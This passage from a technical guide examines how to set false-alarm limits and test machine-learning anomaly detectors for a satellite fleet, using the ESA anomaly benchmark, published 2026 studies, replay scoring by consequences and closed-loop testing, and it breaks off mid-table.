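For the confirmed detector, this gives a limit of 0.375 false alarms per satellite-year for safe mode and 0.0375 for thruster control. The detector's actual rate is 0.053, which meets the limit for safe mode but not for thruster control. The operator gains nothing from the automatic response at the limit, so it makes sense to require a lower rate.

The break-even rule compares a response only with doing nothing, but the operator can often choose a different response. Even if precision rose to 35%, thruster control would still be a poor choice when safe mode could prevent the same loss at a tenth of the cost. Thruster control makes sense mainly when safe mode is unavailable or too slow.

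The figure of 2 days for a needless safe mode also leaves out the kind of danger that Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor ran into. If a needless safe mode had a 2% chance of destroying the satellite, that would add 20 days to $C$ and raise the break-even point to 31%, so the confirmed alarm would no longer justify safe mode. The decision changes at roughly a 1% chance of destruction, so the operator needs good evidence that safe mode works before relying on the 2-day figure.

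### How the answer changes with the fault rate

The rate of real faults may be harder to estimate than the rate of false alarms because faults are so rare. In the table below, the confirmed detector stays the same and only the wheel failure rate varies.

| Real faults per satellite-year | Faults a year in the fleet | Precision | Safe mode justified? | Thruster control justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
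| 0.002 | 1 | 2.8% | No | No |
| 0.01 | 5 | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| 0.02 | 10 | 22.2% | Yes | No |
| 0.04 | 20 | 36.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 50 | 58.8% | Yes | Yes |

Thruster control breaks even at 0.028 faults per satellite-year, or 14 a year across the fleet. A fleet that averages ten faults a year has about a one-in-seven chance of seeing 14 or more in any given year, so a single year with that many would not be enough to justify thruster control.

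The fault rate can also change during the mission. If the operator launches new satellites with more reliable wheels, a larger share of the alarms from those satellites will be false, even with the same software. The operator should therefore record the fault rate used to set the limit on false alarms, and recalculate the limit when that rate changes.

### Confirmation takes time

Wheel 2 seizes at minute 40. To finish before then, a switch to the spare has to begin by minute 35, safe mode by minute 38 and thruster control by minute 39. NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) requires a response to work faster than the "time to criticality", meaning the time to damage.

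Suppose the detector first finds abnormal telemetry at minute 20 and waits ten minutes for confirmation. The alarm comes at minute 30, with five minutes to spare for a wheel switch. The handbook recommends asking what the worst result would be if a threshold or waiting time were doubled, tripled, halved or cut to a tenth. Doubling the wait would delay the alarm until minute 40, when the wheel seizes. Cutting it to one minute would bring the alarm forward to minute 21, but many of the false alarms would probably return.

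In the example, the drop in recall from 80% to 75% means one more missed fault every two years across the fleet. That removes an average of 25 days of service a year, while the reduction in false alarms saves 473 days if the response is safe mode. The trade-off is clearly worthwhile for a wheel that takes 40 minutes to fail, but a ten-minute wait would reduce useful recall to zero for a fault that does its damage in five minutes.

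Raising the detector's threshold can also delay detection. Lo and colleagues point out that a failing component's readings often move steadily further from normal, so a detector with a higher threshold may catch the fault later rather than miss it. A recall requirement should therefore include a deadline. For example, it could require the detector to catch 75% of bearing faults by minute 35.

The deadline has to cover the whole sequence from detection to the end of the response. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues analyze a hypothetical planetary probe with a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer if the software stops responding. While the probe is entering orbit, the timer detects 95% of the computer failures it can cover, but it provides no benefit because the restart always takes so long that the probe loses control and misses its orbit.

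The operator also has to reduce $B$ if the response sometimes fails. If the detector identifies the right wheel in 90% of cases and the switch works in 95% of those, the 7.5 faults caught each year lead to only 6.4 successful switches.

### Repeated readings can share a cause

The example assumes that requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms only tenfold. The second check filters out brief noise, but the causes of false alarms often last longer than the minute between checks. A broken current sensor will probably give the same wrong reading at the next check, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre may continue for half an hour. If false alarms in successive checks were independent, the probability would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion, and the whole fleet would have one false alarm in about 3,800 years.

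Separate sensors provide better confirmation, although they can also fail together. The Space Launch System generally requires two measurements to agree before an abort, which its engineers call detection and confirmation. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) analyses an example with four pressure sensors and three computers, using some published failure rates and some fictitious ones. The software averages the four readings and recommends an abort if the average falls below 25 pounds per square inch. If the true pressure is 40, one sensor stuck at zero lowers the average to 30, but two lower it to 20 and cause a false alarm.

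In this example, each sensor has about a seven-in-a-million chance of failing to zero during a ten-minute flight. If the sensors failed independently, any particular pair would have about a five-in-100-billion chance of both failing this way. The calculated chance of losing all four sensors through a shared cause is about 400 times larger. Every leading contributor to false alarms in the analysis is a shared-cause failure, and the largest involve the computers rather than the sensors. Melcher and colleagues mention loose cables, vibration and design faults as possible causes.

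For wheel 2, a rise in housing temperature would be better confirmation than another high current reading, because a worn bearing produces heat and a faulty current sensor does not. Temperature responds more slowly than current, though, so the operator has to allow for the extra delay. Software can also discard implausible readings before they reach the detector, which may prevent false alarms without a long wait. Johnson and colleagues report that some checks of this kind proved very valuable on the Space Launch System and others less so.

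Shared causes also affect how false alarms are spread across the fleet. An average of 26 a year could mean one every two weeks or 26 on the same afternoon. Kotowski and colleagues report that engineers would accept a false alarm the first time a new kind of rare nominal event occurs, as long as the detector does not repeat it. This is reasonable when a person reads the alarm, but if alarms trigger safe mode automatically, a new manoeuvre carried out by all 500 satellites on the same day could put the whole fleet into safe mode.

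### When the costs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows the cost of such rare losses. The value of 50 for $B$ is the product of two guesses, so the threshold calculated from it is less precise than its decimal place suggests. A team that wanted to use thruster control could choose a larger $B$ to justify it.

The operator can test a range of values for $B$. With the confirmed detector, safe mode is worthwhile if $B$ is greater than about 7 days, and thruster control if it is greater than about 70. Suppose the engineers agree only that $B$ is between 10 and 500 days. If the cost of 2 is right, safe mode is justified across this whole range, so they don't need to settle on a number to allow it. Thruster control is justified in only part of the range, so the operator has good reason not to allow it until there is better evidence about $B$.

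Ranges are less helpful for losses that the operator could not absorb. Averages suit a fleet of 500 satellites that fail one at a time, because gains and losses can balance out over the years. They are less suitable for a single expensive spacecraft or for an error that affects the whole fleet at once. Lo and colleagues note that one needless abort could put the entire rocket programme at risk, and that engineers were still debating how to weigh that risk against the danger to the crew.

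Hard limits can cover these cases. Lo and colleagues give an invented example in which a rocket fails to reach orbit on 10% of missions, and the programme allows the crew to die on no more than 1%. The abort system must therefore save the crew in at least nine out of ten failures, regardless of the price put on a life. For the satellite fleet, the operator could let detector alarms hold no more than five satellites in safe mode at once, and forbid the detector from using the propellant reserved for the end of the mission. Choosing these limits still takes judgement, but engineers and managers can discuss them without first agreeing on the price of a lost satellite.

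### Published requirements

Published requirements for spacecraft fault management tend to describe what the system must do without giving an acceptable error rate. Johnson and colleagues write that most fault management has been designed case by case, with some qualitative requirements such as surviving any single failure. NASA's draft handbook notes that most missions have at least one false positive. It lists false positives and undetected faults among the subjects that requirements should cover, but the list sets no rate for either. The list also includes how much propellant or battery life a fault may use, protection against irreversible actions, and a "do no harm" category, under which fault management must not make things worse than the failure it is meant to correct.

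NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft requires them to detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or crew health, but it too gives no numerical rate. The Space Launch System's navigation system must be able to detect a second fault after the first, according to *Optimization of Second Fault Detection Thresholds to Maximize Mission Probability of Success*. In Europe, the engineers who worked with Kotowski and colleagues said their main complaint about existing detectors was too many false alarms. They asked for a "minimal number", but none of the nine requirements they agreed on with the machine-learning team sets a figure.

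A published method for deriving the false-alarm limit would help operators more than a single figure for all spacecraft, because the acceptable rate depends on which response the detector triggers. The wheel detector's rate of 0.053 false alarms per satellite-year is low enough for safe mode but too high for thruster control on the same satellite.

Missed faults are harder to limit for a learned detector than for a conventional one. Johnson and colleagues argue that the main purpose of anomaly detection is to find failures that nobody predicted, so testers can't measure its success against a list of known failures. They suggest testing how the detector handles the full range of mathematically possible values, but this doesn't give the probability of catching a real fault unless testers know how likely those values are. The operator can require 75% recall for named faults such as bearing wear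 or a failed motor drive. Other faults have no reliable recall figure, so the operator should leave the possible benefit of catching them out of $B$ when deciding whether the detector may act.

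## Testing the detector on recorded telemetry

Operators have years of stored telemetry with known outcomes, which makes it a natural place to start measuring a detector's errors. The test team replays the data in time order, records when the detector would have raised an alarm, and compares the alarms with a list of actual events on the satellite. Mistakes during replay do no harm, and the test is quick. Alcarria and colleagues replayed 161 months of one mission's telemetry in about 47 hours on an ordinary processor, including monthly retraining. But the list of events has to be accurate, and a poor choice of training data or scoring formula can make a bad detector look excellent.

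### What the ESA benchmark contains

The largest public example is a dataset and test procedure from ESA, which Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues describe in *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*. The dataset contains telemetry from three missions, with 224 channels (telemetry parameters), 821 telecommands and about 2.3 billion data points. It marks 1,430 events, which together cover about 1% of the data, and only 157 of them are anomalies.

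The third mission was a poor test. Its telemetry has many gaps and long stretches of constant values, it includes no telecommands, and its eight anomalies are trivial to find. The team kept it in the dataset but compared detectors only on Missions 1 and 2.

The team built the list of events starting from the reports that ESA's engineers file when something goes wrong. Engineers write these reports for each other, so the reports give approximate times and name only a few of the affected channels. The team then searched the whole record with the help of detection algorithms. Kotowski and colleagues write that the algorithms surprised the engineers by finding several real anomalies missing from the reports. An operator that scored its detector against its fault reports alone would count such discoveries as false alarms.

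The method can't add faults that both people and algorithms missed. Recall measured this way is therefore the share of known faults that the detector finds, and its recall for all faults may be lower.

ESA's team marked anomalies separately in each channel, so a tester can check whether a detector identifies the right part of the satellite. For the invented fleet, the list would include the failed wheel and the minute of the first symptom. The team took particular care over start times, because the end of a long anomaly is often hard to determine.

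ESA also disguised the data to protect sensitive information by renaming the channels, rescaling their values and stretching each mission's timeline by an undisclosed factor. A tester can measure precision and recall on the disguised data, but an operator needs its own telemetry to measure false alarms per satellite-year or to check whether an alarm would have come before a wheel seized at minute 40.

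### Which events should raise an alarm

The benchmark has four categories of event, each with its own rule about alarms.

| Category | Events | Meaning | Should it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 157 | An unusual change that nobody planned or wanted, such as a hardware failure | Every time |
| Rare nominal event | 716 | An unusual change that engineers expected, such as a manoeuvre or an eclipse | Only the first of its kind |
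| Communication gap | 401 | An unusually long gap in the data, not directly related to a known anomaly | No, unless the mission asks for it |
| Invalid segment | 156 | Corrupted or forbidden values, not directly related to a known anomaly | No, unless the mission asks for it |

Whether a change is an anomaly or a rare nominal event depends on its cause as well as its shape. If engineers command a unit to reset, the reset is a rare nominal event, but if the unit resets by itself, the reset is an anomaly. The telemetry can look almost the same in both cases, so a detector without access to the telecommands has no good way to tell them apart.

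When a satellite first performs a new type of operation, such as a new calibration, engineers tolerate an alarm because past telemetry does not show whether the operation is harmless. Kotowski and colleagues propose not penalising the detector for this first alarm, then measuring how often it flags repeats of the same operation. If the fleet performs 200 further calibrations of that type and the detector flags ten of them, the rate is 5%.

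None of the detectors in the published benchmark can explicitly distinguish rare nominal events from anomalies, so the main results treat both as events to find. This makes a large difference on Mission 2, which has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. A detector that flagged all 644 and nothing else would get a perfect score, but fewer than 5% of its alarms would be anomalies. If those alarms triggered safe mode, the satellite would suspend its mission because of hundreds of planned operations.

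An operator testing an automatic response should count every alarm on a rare nominal event as false, including the first. If a false alarm triggers a thruster firing, the firing uses the same amount of propellant whether or not the detector has seen that kind of event before.

### Nine requirements for a detector

ESA's engineers and the machine-learning team also agreed on nine requirements for detectors in space operations. The table lists them and adds what each would mean for the wheel detector.

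| Requirement | Priority | Meaning for the wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Give a yes-or-no answer | Must | A score alone cannot start a response |
| Model relationships between channels | Must | A current of 0.5 amperes is abnormal only at certain speeds |
| Work on live data without future samples | Must | The alarm has to come before the wheel seizes |
| Learn from known anomalies | Should | Earlier bearing failures show what wear looks like |
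| List the affected channels | Should | The response has to stop the right wheel |
| Use telecommands and other background data | Should | A commanded change of speed explains a higher current |
| Learn from engineers' feedback | Should | A familiar calibration should not start another response |
| Handle irregular sampling and gaps | Should | Missing data does not mean that a wheel has stopped |
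| Run on one high-end PC | Should | An onboard detector has to fit a much smaller computer |

The priorities come from the benchmark paper. An earlier account by the same team gave live operation the priority "should". That priority is reasonable on the ground, where telemetry arrives in batches, but it would make no sense for a detector that has 35 minutes to start a wheel switch.

None of the algorithms checked in TimeEval, a large public toolkit, met all nine requirements. The priorities are also based on the assumption that a person will read the alarm. An engineer can look for the cause of an alarm that arrives without a list of channels, but an automatic wheel switch cannot, so the operator should treat the channel list as a "must". Learning from feedback reduces repeated false alarms, but it also changes the detector, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

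### Training only on the past

For Missions 1 and 2, the team trains each detector on the first half of the record and tests it on the second. This gives 84 months of training data for Mission 1 and 21 for Mission 2, measured on the disguised timelines. The team reserves the last three months of each training period for checking the model during development. A random split would make the test much easier, because it could put the first hour of a disturbance in the training data and the second hour in the test data.

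Future data can also leak into a test less obviously. Many toolkits run an unsupervised detector, which learns without labelled faults, over the whole record at once and pick out the most unusual points. The results then depend on how extreme the telemetry becomes in later years, which wouldn't be available in operation. Kotowski and colleagues changed the toolkit so that it sets thresholds, channel scaling and the expected share of anomalies using only the training half.

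Filling in missing readings can cause the same problem. If the wheel current is 0.40 amperes at minute 10 and 0.50 at minute 20, a straight line between them gives 0.45 at minute 15. But at minute 15, the detector would not yet have had the minute-20 reading. The team instead repeats the last known value until a new one arrives.

For a fleet, it makes sense to use the same cut-off date for every satellite. Suppose the operator trained the detector on data from 400 satellites and tested it on the other 100 over the same period. A solar flare or software update that affected all 500 would then appear in both sets, and the test would not show how the detector responds to such an event the first time one occurs.

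A strict division by time also tests whether the detector still works as the satellite ages. In Mission 1, several groups of channels behave very differently in the last 18 months. A detector trained on the first half of the data has to handle that change without having been trained on it. If the operator plans to retrain the detector every month, the replay should include the retraining, with each version using only the data available at that point.

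### Why older tests were too easy

Before ESA released its dataset, researchers mostly used two from NASA. SMAP comes from a satellite that measures soil moisture, and MSL from the Mars Science Laboratory mission. More than 200 publications mention them. Kotowski and colleagues summarise a critique by Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, who found that many of the anomalies were trivial to detect, the labels were inconsistent, and anomalies were far more common than in real operations. Wu and Keogh also criticised a "run-to-failure" bias, where anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording. A detector could score well on such data by flagging later points more readily.

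Kotowski and colleagues add that researchers often misunderstand the structure of the data. The 82 channels in SMAP and MSL are separate fragments that are not synchronised with each other, so a detector cannot learn from them how a wheel's current depends on its speed and temperature. Anomalies cover about 9% of the samples, compared with about 1% for all marked events in ESA's dataset.

A popular scoring method called point adjustment made the results look even better. If a detector flags even one sample in an anomaly, the method counts every sample in that anomaly as correctly detected. This is partly reasonable, because one alarm is enough to get an engineer's attention, but it can also give a high score to a detector that flags samples at random.

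Suppose a recording has 10,000 normal samples and one anomaly lasting 1,000 samples, roughly the same proportion as in SMAP and MSL. A detector that flags 1% of samples at random will flag about 100 normal samples and ten in the anomaly, giving it a precision of 9% and a recall of 1%. The chance that it flags at least one sample in the anomaly is over 99.99%, so point adjustment credits it with all 1,000. Its precision then rises to 91% and its recall to 100%, even though it flags samples at random.

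Much of this apparent success comes from the high density of anomalies. If the same anomaly made up only 1.14% of the recording, as marked events do in ESA's dataset, the random detector would flag about 870 normal samples and its adjusted precision would be about 54%, which is still very high for random guessing.

### Scoring whole events

ESA's main score counts each event once, however long it lasts. A detector finds an event if it flags at least one moment during the event. A detection that overlaps no marked event counts as a false event.

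Counting events has a weakness of its own. A detector that flagged the entire recording would find every event, and because its single endless detection overlaps real events, it would have no false ones. The benchmark therefore uses a correction by Mohamed El Amine Sehili and Zonghua Zhang, which reduces precision according to how much normal time the detector flags. With $TP$ for the events found, $FP$ for the false events, $FN$ for the events missed, $t_{FP}$ for the normal time flagged and $t_N$ for all normal time, corrected precision and recall are

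$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\left(1-\frac{t_{FP}}{t_N}\right),\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The F0.5 score combines them into one number between 0 and 1, giving precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

Suppose a detector finds eight of ten events, raises two false ones and flags 1% of normal time. Its corrected precision is 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792, and its recall is 0.8, so its F0.5 score is about 0.79. If it flagged all normal time, both its corrected precision and its F0.5 score would be zero.

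The weighting reflects the engineers' complaint about false alarms. A detector that found only six of the ten events but raised no false alarms would score 0.88, well above the first detector's score. Whether it would also protect a satellite better depends on what the alarms trigger.

### Telemanom on six channels and on all of them

The benchmark's main baseline is Telemanom, a forecasting detector that NASA engineers published in 2018 with the SMAP and MSL data. By default, it forecasts ten samples from the previous 250 and smooths the forecast errors. Its threshold changes with the recent errors, so it takes a larger error to raise an alarm on a channel that is always noisy. ESA's team adapted Telemanom for large datasets and for training data that contain anomalies.

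Telemanom also has a pruning rule that ignores errors below a fixed minimum. The original minimum of 0.05 was much too high for ESA's data. The team chose 0.007 after looking at errors in the training data and describes the choice as highly subjective.

On six related channels from Mission 1, Telemanom without pruning has a precision of 0.148, a recall of 0.894 and an F0.5 of 0.178. With pruning, precision rises to 0.999 and F0.5 to 0.786, but recall falls to 0.424. The neural network is the same in both cases, so an operator has to test the model, threshold and later processing together, and repeat the test if any of them changes.

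Pruned Telemanom scores 0.786, close to the 0.79 of the detector in the example above, but it misses almost six events in ten instead of two and raises hardly any false alarms. A test report should therefore always give precision and recall alongside F0.5.

When the team trained and tested pruned Telemanom on all of Mission 1's channels, precision dropped to 0.050 and F0.5 to 0.061, while recall rose to 0.870. The detector was monitoring 58 channels instead of six, and each one can produce false detections. The channels also influence each other, so a false detection in one often spreads to others. The two tests don't contain exactly the same events, but the smaller set also did better in a more direct comparison by the team.

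A detector that is allowed to act on its own should probably monitor few channels. The wheel detector needs only 12, for the current, speed and temperature of each of four wheels. The operator can still run a second detector on the other channels to alert engineers.

On Mission 2, a much simpler method, the isolation forest, beat Telemanom. It flags data points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Applied to short windows of 11 channels, it reached a precision of 0.951, a recall of 0.940 and an F0.5 of 0.949. But most events in this test were rare nominal events with large, sudden changes. When the team scored anomalies alone, no detector accurately identified all nine in Mission 2's test data, and the best result on all channels was 0.079.

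Kotowski and colleagues conclude that widely used algorithms are not yet suitable for deployment, even for alerting engineers. The researchers mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results, but the all-channel detectors would have to improve a great deal to be usable.

### A threshold that adapts to rare values

Pruned Telemanom relies on a minimum chosen by hand for particular missions. In September 2026, Alcarria and colleagues published a method that calculates the threshold from the data. It uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often unusually large values occur, such as the highest flood in a century.

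The detector first calculates anomaly scores for a period of calibration data. It takes the value $u$ that 98% of the scores stay below and looks at how far the remaining 2% exceed it. It then fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. The curve has a scale $\sigma$, which describes their typical size, and a shape $\xi$, which describes how quickly larger values become rare. With $p$ for the share of scores above $u$ and $\alpha$ for the share that should exceed the final threshold $T$, the formula is

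$$T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

The study sets $\alpha$ to 1%, so $p/\alpha$ is 2. With illustrative values of 0.50 for $u$, 0.10 for $\sigma$ and 0.2 for $\xi$, the threshold is 0.574. If there are fewer than 30 excesses to fit, the method instead uses the 99th percentile of the calibration scores.

Each month the threshold moves only 5% of the way from its old value to the newly calculated one, so it takes about 14 months to cover half the distance to a new stable level. This stops one unusual month from making the detector much less sensitive, but it also makes the threshold slow to adapt when a satellite permanently changes how it operates. Retraining the model monthly may compensate for this.

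An $\alpha$ of 1% is far too high for a detector that starts actions by itself. With one check a minute, each satellite would cross the threshold about 14 times a day. Alcarria and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ is a target, not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The operator could set $\alpha$ to one in a million, but the threshold would then depend much more on the curve's shape, $\xi$. With $\xi$ at 0.2, the threshold would be about 3.6, but it should be 2.2 if the true shape were 0.1, or 6.7 if it were 0.3. At an $\alpha$ of 1%, the same uncertainty changes the threshold by less than 0.01. One satellite produces a one-in-a-million score about once every two years, so a month of calibration data gives very little information about where to set that threshold.

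The study trained its detectors on one month of data from all channels and tested them on the next. On Mission 1, precision was 0.852, recall 0.408 and F0.5 0.700. On Mission 2, precision was 0.721, recall 0.621 and F0.5 0.698. These scores are good for a method that needs no labelled faults, but the detector missed about six in ten events on Mission 1.

The study also reports the true negative rate, the share of normal samples that the detector leaves unflagged. It was 0.977 on Mission 1 and 0.801 on Mission 2, where the detector flagged about 20% of normal time, or nearly five hours a day. No operator could let such a detector control a satellite, even though its F0.5 was almost the same as on Mission 1.

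Precision can stay fairly high in these conditions because it is calculated from events. The method joins detections less than six hours apart, so a day full of false alarms may count as one false event. A detector that raises alarms a fifth of the time will also overlap some real events by chance, particularly long ones. Joining alarms makes sense in a report for engineers, but if alarms trigger automatic responses, the first false one could fire a thruster before later alarms are joined to it.

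The Mission 2 score is in some doubt. Alcarria and colleagues describe it as corrected for normal time flagged as anomalous, and their F0.5 follows from the precision they report. If that precision is actually the uncorrected figure, the corrected F0.5 would be about 0.59.

### Comparing the 2026 studies

Two other studies from 2026 use the ESA dataset. One of them, *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, July 2026), compared three neural networks trained on labelled events and two statistical methods that need no labels. On all channels of Mission 1, the best model was a graph attention network, which learns how strongly each channel should influence the others. Its F0.5 was 0.781, against 0.061 for pruned Telemanom. But on six channels, the same type of network had a recall of only 0.012.

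The large improvement on all channels needs independent confirmation. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the correction for flagged normal time, so their scores can be higher than ESA's for the same alarms. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They define accuracy as events found divided by the sum of events found, events missed and false events. By that formula accuracy cannot exceed recall, but the network with a recall of 0.012 has an accuracy of 0.898. Another network has identical results for two missions and sets of channels, and several F0.5 scores for the statistical methods don't follow from the precision and recall beside them.

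In a March study, Goetze and colleagues examined whether a detector could fit on a small satellite's computer. They used the six Mission 1 channels and a forecasting model with a threshold like Telemanom's. The full model had a precision of 0.998, a recall of 0.723 and an F0.5 of 0.927. A smaller version needed 59 kilobytes of working memory, 97% less than the full model, and had an F0.5 of 0.888.

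Recall, however, fell to 0.616, so the share of missed events rose from 28% to 38%. Much of this loss doesn't show in F0.5 because that score gives precision more weight than recall. In the same study, shrinking a model that labels telemetry directly as normal or abnormal cut its recall from 0.369 to 0.169. The operator should therefore run the replay again with the exact version that will fly.

The score of 0.927 is also not directly comparable with Telemanom's 0.786 on the same channels, because Goetze and colleagues merge events less than 60 seconds apart and allow some credit for alarms that come slightly early. They also note that their threshold works on batches of data. A replay for an automatic response therefore has to record when the batch was complete and the alarm could first have gone out, which may be later than the start of the period the detector marks as abnormal.

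| Study and detector | Data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Main difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, pruned Telemanom | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 | ESA's standard test |
| Kotowski and colleagues, pruned Telemanom | Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 | ESA's standard test |
| Kotowski and colleagues, isolation forest | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 | ESA's standard test |
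| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 | Monthly retraining, tested from month 2 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 2, all channels | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 | Monthly retraining, tested from month 2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | Mission 1, all channels | 0.832 | 0.627 | 0.781 | No correction for flagged normal time |
| Goetze and colleagues, full model | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 | Own rules for merging and early alarms |
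| Goetze and colleagues, small model | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.888 | Own rules for merging and early alarms |

The test period also affects the score. Alcarria and colleagues include the early part of Mission 1 in their test, and that part has a dense cluster of similar events. Their running score stayed above 0.9 there and then declined. ESA's standard test uses only the second half of the mission.

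Even the baselines differ between papers. Alcarria and colleagues give 0.241 as ESA's best all-channel score on Mission 2, whereas the published benchmark gives 0.079. They cite a preprint, so their number may come from another version. They also describe the detectors that scored 0.786 and 0.949 as supervised, meaning trained on labelled faults, but in ESA's paper the isolation forest is unsupervised and Telemanom learns to forecast normal data. An operator choosing between detectors would do better to run them all on its own telemetry with the same scoring code.

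A plain limit can serve as a sanity check in that comparison. Kotowski and colleagues included a rule that flags any value more than five standard deviations from a channel's average. It scored 0.253 on the six Mission 1 channels, far below pruned Telemanom. But ESA had picked these missions because they contained anomalies that are hard to catch with ordinary limits, so the gap may be smaller on a typical satellite.

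### Why a good score does not justify a response

F0.5 weights all missed events equally, and all false events equally. ESA's annotators included real anomalies that have no effect on operations, because leaving them out would have required a subjective judgement and penalised detectors for finding them. This is fair when comparing algorithms, but it means that finding a harmless anomaly counts as much as finding a wheel that is about to seize.

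The preference for precision can also favor the worse detector. In the earlier example, one detector found eight of ten events with two false alarms, and the other found six with none. Suppose all ten events are failing wheels and the response is safe mode. Using the earlier illustrative values, each fault caught saves 50 days of service and each needless safe mode loses two. The first detector saves a net 396 days and the second saves 300, although the second has the higher F0.5.

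An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps the event at any point, however late it comes. ESA's benchmark has a secondary score for timing, based on a survey of engineers, which falls to one half when the alarm comes halfway through the marked event. If the marked event for wheel 2 ended when the wheel seized at minute 40, an alarm at minute 30 would score only about 0.05, despite leaving enough time to switch wheels. If the mark continued for two weeks after the seizure, an alarm two hours after the first symptom would score almost 1, even though the wheel had already seized.

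Pruned Telemanom scored 0.197 for timing on the six Mission 1 channels, largely because only about 14% of its detections began after the marked start of the event. Engineers distrust very early alarms because they can't confirm them in the telemetry. For an automatic response, an early alarm could be valuable, or it could be a false alarm that happened to still be active when a real event began, so the test team would have to examine each one.

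### Scoring the replay by its consequences

The operator can use the same replay to calculate what effect the responses would have had. For each alarm, the test team records when it would have gone out, which wheel the detector would have identified as faulty, and which response the rules would have triggered. The team then uses the failure table and the error limits to assign each outcome a value.

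Suppose the recorded telemetry contains ten marked events, of which four are failing wheels and six are faulty current sensors on healthy wheels. Under the rules, the satellite switches to the spare wheel when the readings clearly indicate a fault in one wheel, enters safe mode when the readings from a wheel contradict each other, and uses the thrusters when it seems to be losing control. Detectors A and B each find eight of the events, raise two false alarms and flag 1% of normal time, so both have an F0.5 of 0.79. A needless wheel switch wastes 0.1 days in this example.

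| Outcome | Response | Days per event | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing wheel found in time | Spare wheel | +50 | 4 events, +200 | 2 events, +100 |
| Failing wheel missed | None | 0 | None | 2 events, 0 |
| Faulty sensor found, wheel healthy | Safe mode | −2 | 4 events, −8 | 6 events, −12 |
| Faulty sensor missed | None | 0 | 2 events, 0 | None |
| False event | Spare wheel | −0.1 | 2 events, −0.2 | None |
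| False event | Thruster control | −20 | None | 2 events, −40 |
| Total | | | 191.8 days gained | 48 days gained |

A missed wheel scores zero because the table measures the gain over having no detector. The faulty sensors are real anomalies, so finding them raises a detector's ESA score. But the wheels are healthy, so suspending the mission does no good. The operator could improve both detectors by changing the rules so that contradictory readings trigger an alert to the ground.

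The same table can include late alarms and alarms that identify the wrong component. If one of detector A's four wheel alarms came at minute 36, too late for a wheel switch, the team could cautiously count its gain as zero. A's total would fall to 141.8 days, but its F0.5 would stay the same. An alarm that identifies the wrong wheel also loses the 50 days, and the team should count it as an error even if it overlaps the right event.

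These totals apply only to the test recordings, which usually contain more faults than ordinary operation because the team looks for satellites on which something went wrong. Suppose the two false events came from 40 satellite-years of telemetry. At that rate, 500 satellites would produce 25 false alarms a year. With ten real wheel faults a year and a recall of 80%, only eight of 33 alarms would be real, so precision would be 24%, compared with 80% in the test. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the team should therefore replay long stretches of telemetry that were not selected for faults, and compare the rate for each response with the limit for that response.

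The test should also replay the recorded telemetry from all 500 satellites together, aligned by calendar date, to check whether the alarms would ever have put more than five satellites, the example limit, in safe mode at once.

A replay becomes unreliable after the detector's first response, because the recorded satellite never made that response. If the detector would have started safe mode at noon, the telemetry from one o'clock no longer describes what would have happened. The team should ignore further alarms on that satellite until engineers would have restored it, two days later in this example. Recordings of real faults have a similar problem, since engineers may have switched off a failing wheel before it seized. The time to damage then has to come from physical tests or a simulation, and only a simulation or the satellite itself can show whether switching wheels would have worked.

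## Testing the detector and the response together

In a closed-loop test, an alarm starts the response, the response changes the satellite, and the changed telemetry goes back into the detector. A detector with excellent offline scores can still fail such a test by starting the wrong action or starting the right one twice. ECSS recommends that interactions between machine-learning software and the systems around it be a main focus of validation.

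### How a response can cause the next alarm

Suppose the wheel detector correctly raises an alarm on wheel 2. The satellite starts the spare wheel, whose motor draws 0.8 amperes while it speeds up. The spare hardly ever moved in the training data, so the detector flags it as faulty too. With no other wheel available, the software enters safe mode, and the satellite loses two days of service even though the first alarm was correct. The operator could make the detector ignore the spare for the five minutes of the switch, but it would then miss any real fault in the spare during that time.

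The response can also conflict with other software. Switching wheels may briefly turn the satellite fast enough to trigger the conventional rule that starts safe mode. A stored telecommand may start an orbit-change burn at minute 32, before the spare is up to speed. Each program can pass its own tests and still cause problems when it runs with the others.

NASA's DART spacecraft (not the later asteroid mission of the same name) got into a loop of this kind in April 2005. Its task was to approach another satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. According to Satellite Today (2006), the software restarted its navigation processing when two sets of data disagreed. It then relied on an inaccurate GPS receiver, so the disagreement grew and the software kept restarting, about every three minutes. The bad navigation data caused excessive thruster firings, and the propellant ran out early.

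The receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, according to *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap*, and nobody had installed the software patch that would have corrected them. Ground staff noticed navigation anomalies during the first eight hours, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. DART eventually hit MUBLCOM and pushed it into a higher orbit.

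Restarting the software could not correct an error in the receiver. Tests of the wheel detector should therefore include faults that the response cannot fix, such as a failure in electronics that all four current sensors share. Switching to the spare wheel would not correct the false reading, and the detector might then flag the spare as faulty too.

### From simulation to orbit

No single test setting is both realistic and cheap enough to cover every case, so it makes sense to use four in order.

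| Test setting | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
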